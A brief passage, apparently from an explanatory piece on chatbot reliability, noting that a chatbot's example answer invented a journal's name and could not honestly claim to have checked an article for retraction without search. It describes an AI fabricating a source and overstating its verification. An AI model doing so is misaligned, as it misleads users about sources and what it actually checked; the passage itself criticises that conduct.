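The journal's name is invented too. Without search, the same chatbot could not honestly write the second paragraph. It would have to say that it was answering from memory, had not opened the article or looked for a retraction, and was doubtful because unproven cancer treatments rarely succeed.
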